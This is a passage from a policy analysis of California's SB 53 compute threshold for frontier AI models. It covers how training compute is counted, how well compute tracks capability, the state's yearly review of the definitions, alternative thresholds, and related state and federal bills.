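Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computing as pre-training, though phi-4 is an extreme case. The EU counts this computing, but Biden's order did not. SB 53 doesn't mention it. Generating the data comes before "the original training run", which suggests that it doesn't count, but the list after "shall include" may not be complete. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, synthetic data that took a quarter as much computing as the first run would add 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to pass the threshold without any reinforcement learning.

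Epoch believes current rules also fail to count the computing power used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. SB 53's wording may cover more of this than Epoch suggests. Running a reward model is fairly clearly computing "for" reinforcement learning, though it is less clear that training one beforehand counts.

Computing used to answer users doesn't count toward the threshold, because a frontier model is one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and answering a question isn't training. Bogen, however, thinks it's unclear whether the definition takes account of this computing. Letting a model run for an hour before each answer doesn't raise its total. Neither does giving it a web browser or a place to run code, though such tools can improve its results a good deal.

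### How well training compute measures ability

These omissions matter more because the total is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. It was for some years, including when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model.

Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, weakened the link between training computing and capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same base model with reasoning training and more time to think. o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, up from 50%. Epoch's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much computing as the original training. Part of the gain came from the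 longer thinking, and SB 53 doesn't count the computing used for that.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and very likely took less computing power to train. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers use about a tenth of the pre-training compute for the same performance. It calls this estimate rough because the data is limited and the result varies with the test. If the estimate is close, a model trained today with 2 × 10^25 operations could match one trained with older methods that was well over California's threshold.

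Computing power and test scores are still linked. When Epoch AI estimated the computing power behind several non-reasoning models from their test scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate that close is useful for a rule meant to pick out models ten or a hundred times larger than the rest, but it is too rough to settle whether a model near the threshold is over it. Epoch didn't try the method on reasoning models because it suspected they follow a different pattern. It also expected reinforcement learning to use so much computing power that the best models would again be the ones with the most training. SB 53 would count that computing power, since it includes post-training.

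Open-weight models are harder for the law to handle, because companies that build on them may have no duties under it. In October 2026 the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This supports Curl's second worry. A company can now use very little computing power of its own and still offer a model that would have been at the frontier earlier in the year.

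### How many models are above the line

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly which models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 gave numerical estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labelled the second estimate "speculative" and thought that anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was plausible, so Claude Opus 4 may have been below the threshold. Epoch gave no figure for several other large models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

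Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80), and more than 200 by 2030. About 30 is still the best available guess for the end of 2026. These projections count a base model and all its post-trained versions as one model, but SB 53 requires a separate transparency report for each substantially modified version, so the number of reports could be higher.

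Estimates for a single model can fall on both sides of the law's threshold. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, which would be below the threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the model at 100 to 200 times Kimi K2's 3 × 10^24, or 3 to 6 × 10^26, which would be well above it.

Even less is known about newer models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, but it also estimates that the computing used for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Developers seem much more likely to have stopped publishing the details than to have stopped increasing the size of their runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong discussion, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5.

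Disclosure varies by company. Epoch made what it calls high-precision estimates for models from Meta, Nvidia and several Chinese developers, mostly from their parameter counts and the size of their training data. Inflection AI published its total computing power itself. None of Epoch's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models were rated high-precision. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from those three companies.

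SB 53 does little to change this, because a transparency report need not state the model's training compute. A company that publishes a report presumably believes its model is above 10^26 operations. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether its model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law.

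## How the definition can be revised

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, if a legislature set its threshold at the compute used to train today's largest model, the largest model a year later would use four times that amount. California's legislature anticipated this and included a yearly review in SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.14).

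### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions. The goal is for "frontier model" to apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

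The department can only recommend changes, which need a new bill to become law. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect at the start of 2028.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made revision quicker, because it let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation. That draft put the 10^26 figure in its definition of a developer, so the Attorney General could presumably have changed the figure too. The California State Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of this power among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. One likely objection is that the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, would also have decided which developers the law covered.

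The department took public input through an online form until 1 June 2026. The form had a field for each of the three definitions and another for anything else, and the department said it might publish the responses with the submitters' names. Neither the responses nor a recommendation appears to be public yet. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and not yet filed.

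### What the review leaves fixed

"Foundation model" isn't on the list of definitions the department must review, so the department has no instruction to ask whether the three conditions still make sense or whether "broad" needs its own definition. Even if it recommended a lower threshold for biological models, a genome model that failed the design condition would stay outside the law, because the goal for "frontier model" mentions only foundation models. The Legislature can rewrite any definition at any time, but the yearly report won't prompt it to rewrite this one.

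The department can review most of the disputes about counting, because the counting clause is part of the definition of a frontier model. It could recommend wording on synthetic data and distillation, or on whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the original developer's computing. It could also recommend adding affiliates' computing together, as the law already does with their revenue. For a company like Cursor, these details probably matter more than a new computing threshold would.

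Taken literally, the goal of covering models "at the frontier" means raising the threshold as training runs grow. A model that was over the threshold in 2026 would then drop out of the law once developers had trained bigger ones, though it would be no safer than before. If the threshold stays the same, more companies cross it every year, including some well behind the leaders. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The section contains no guidance on how the department should weigh these considerations, beyond a general reference to the law's purposes.

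### What the department must weigh

The section lists five considerations:

- similar thresholds in international standards, and in federal law, guidance or regulations, for managing catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether people can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to them
- how complex it is to work out who and what the law covers
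- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

The last three closely match determination time, measurability and external verifiability, which are listed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Working Group that Newsom convened. The match is probably deliberate, since *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, credits the group's recommendations for the July 2025 amendments.

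The Working Group notes that a developer can estimate training compute while budgeting for a run, but test results exist only after training, and evidence of a model's effect on society only after release. A state can't sensibly regulate how a developer chooses training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies. The group also warns that implementation can stall if experts disagree about how to measure something. And if companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't. The group says this happened under an earlier AI policy in New York, and SB 53 is exposed to the same problem.

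All three criteria concern how easy a threshold is to apply rather than whether it picks out dangerous models, so a comparison that used only these criteria would favor compute and revenue. The Working Group's own default was to start with the purpose of the rule and consider practical concerns afterward. Under that approach, a threshold meant to address misuse of a particular ability should use tests of that ability, and one meant to address large-scale disruption should use a measure of the model's impact.

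### Four ways to draw the line

| Option | Can a developer tell early? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different compute figure | Yes, from its training plan | Mostly, though the counting disputes remain | Only with data from whoever runs the chips; otherwise by rough estimate |
| Tested capabilities | No, the model must exist first | No, until experts agree on tests and pass marks | Yes, if they get access to the model |
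| Company size or research spending | Yes, from last year's accounts | Revenue is simple; AI research spending is harder to separate out | Often for listed companies, less so for private ones |
| A mixed list, like the EU's Annex XIII | Partly, since a regulator may add a model later | No, it takes judgement | Partly; outsiders can repeat tests but rarely see training data |

A definition based on capability tests would come closest to the law's purpose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition would cover a strong model even if its developer made it by distillation or by building on open weights. But nobody can know before training how a model will compare with its competitors at release, and a model's status could change whenever a competitor released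 something better.

General benchmarks can also miss specialised dangers. As *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly overall. Tests for specific dangers would handle this better. The Working Group calls them promising but asks which are trustworthy enough. Relying on them would also give a company that wanted to avoid being covered by the law a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities.

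The Working Group advises against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by measures such as head count. A size test can also cover very large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this problem because its revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. Research spending would be a better measure of size than revenue. It would include the experiments and abandoned runs that training compute leaves out, and a company couldn't reduce it by splitting one run into two. But spending is measured for a whole company, so the law would still need another rule to determine which models require a report.

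Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lets the regulator consider factors besides the 10^25 figure, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy use of training, test results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that the number misses. This is the most flexible of the four options, but it depends on a regulator that can designate individual models. SB 53 gives nobody that power, so California would need a new institution as well as a new definition.

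The Working Group concluded that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone. Models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, and the threshold needs frequent updates as algorithms improve. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or for what. The group added that developers were shifting computing from training to generating answers, and that distillation and synthetic data complicated the count. If lawmakers use compute at all, the group thought it might work best as an easily applied first filter to identify developers for closer scrutiny. It also wanted a way to change the threshold and to replace the measure altogether.

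SB 53 follows this advice in part. It uses compute as a first filter for large developers, who must then assess what their models can do. But it requires no further assessment of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

### The case for keeping a plain compute threshold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective measure that lets governments act early, whereas tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for. It proposes using test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden on industry is low because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument is weaker now that perhaps 30 models exceed the threshold. Even *Beyond Training* (2026), which criticizes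 existing rules for attaching no duties to the compute used to answer users, would keep using training compute to screen models.

Verification is the weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the training compute that companies report, and SB 53 doesn't even require companies to report it. Requiring the figure in each transparency report, or in a confidential filing with the state, would help a good deal without changing the definition.

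A simple compute threshold seems good enough for a law that mostly requires disclosure. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has some extra paperwork, and companies can plan around a number they know in advance. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, but changing the threshold would do little to cover a small specialised model that also fails the three conditions for a foundation model. The argument gets weaker if the state gains power to stop or shut down models, because wrongly covering a model or missing one would then have much more serious consequences.

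### New York, Illinois and Congress

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, says SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks much like California's.

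The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any AI model, general or specialised, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It did not include SB 53's three conditions. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53, including by counting training and post-training together, so New York probably has the three conditions now too. Illinois may also have adopted them, but a company with a large specialised model should check the text of the Illinois law, SB 315, before relying on California's definition.

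In its review, the department must align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. So far there is no such federal definition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counted three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is the federal proposal closest to California's law. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that it defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" using the same threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which the Commerce Department could adjust by rule. This threshold is the clearest link to SB 53, and whether Congress will also adopt SB 53's three conditions is unsettled. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline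 on 19 November, and its sponsors were asking experts for advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Commerce Department then changed the figure, California could lag by a year or more, because its Legislature would have to pass a bill to match. A federal definition without a generality test would be harder to deal with, because California's Department of Technology would have to align with it while keeping "frontier model" focused on foundation models.

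A fourth federal text is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October 2026 after it leaked. Its compute threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, although Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

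Sacks has a point about a threshold of 10^25, at least if California adopted it without changing anything else. On the estimates for Composer 2, Cursor would then be a frontier developer if Moonshot's computing counted, and would fall just below the threshold if it didn't. Disputes like this over open-weight models are mostly theoretical now but would become common under a lower threshold, so the Legislature should settle whose computing counts before lowering it.

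### Two reports from November 2026

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can build on. It predicts that early choices, such as which companies to cover, will shape how California manages those risks for years. If the law is meant to produce evidence, that seems a reason to set the threshold somewhat low, since one more transparency report takes little work and may contain something useful.

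California's Government Operations Agency went further in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

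If "all" is meant literally, every AI company would have duties, and the 10^26 figure would decide only which companies have the heaviest ones. The state would then have to define "AI company", and SB 53's definition of an AI model is so broad that it covers spam filters. The announcement also mentions oversight for "powerful AI models", so some threshold will probably survive. Training compute would be a poor guide to where the cap on self-improvement should apply, because that risk depends on how a developer uses a model internally. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still help design a much larger one.

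Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due the same month. A new bill could take up both Newsom's proposals and the department's, and also amend the definition of a foundation model, which the department's review does not cover.
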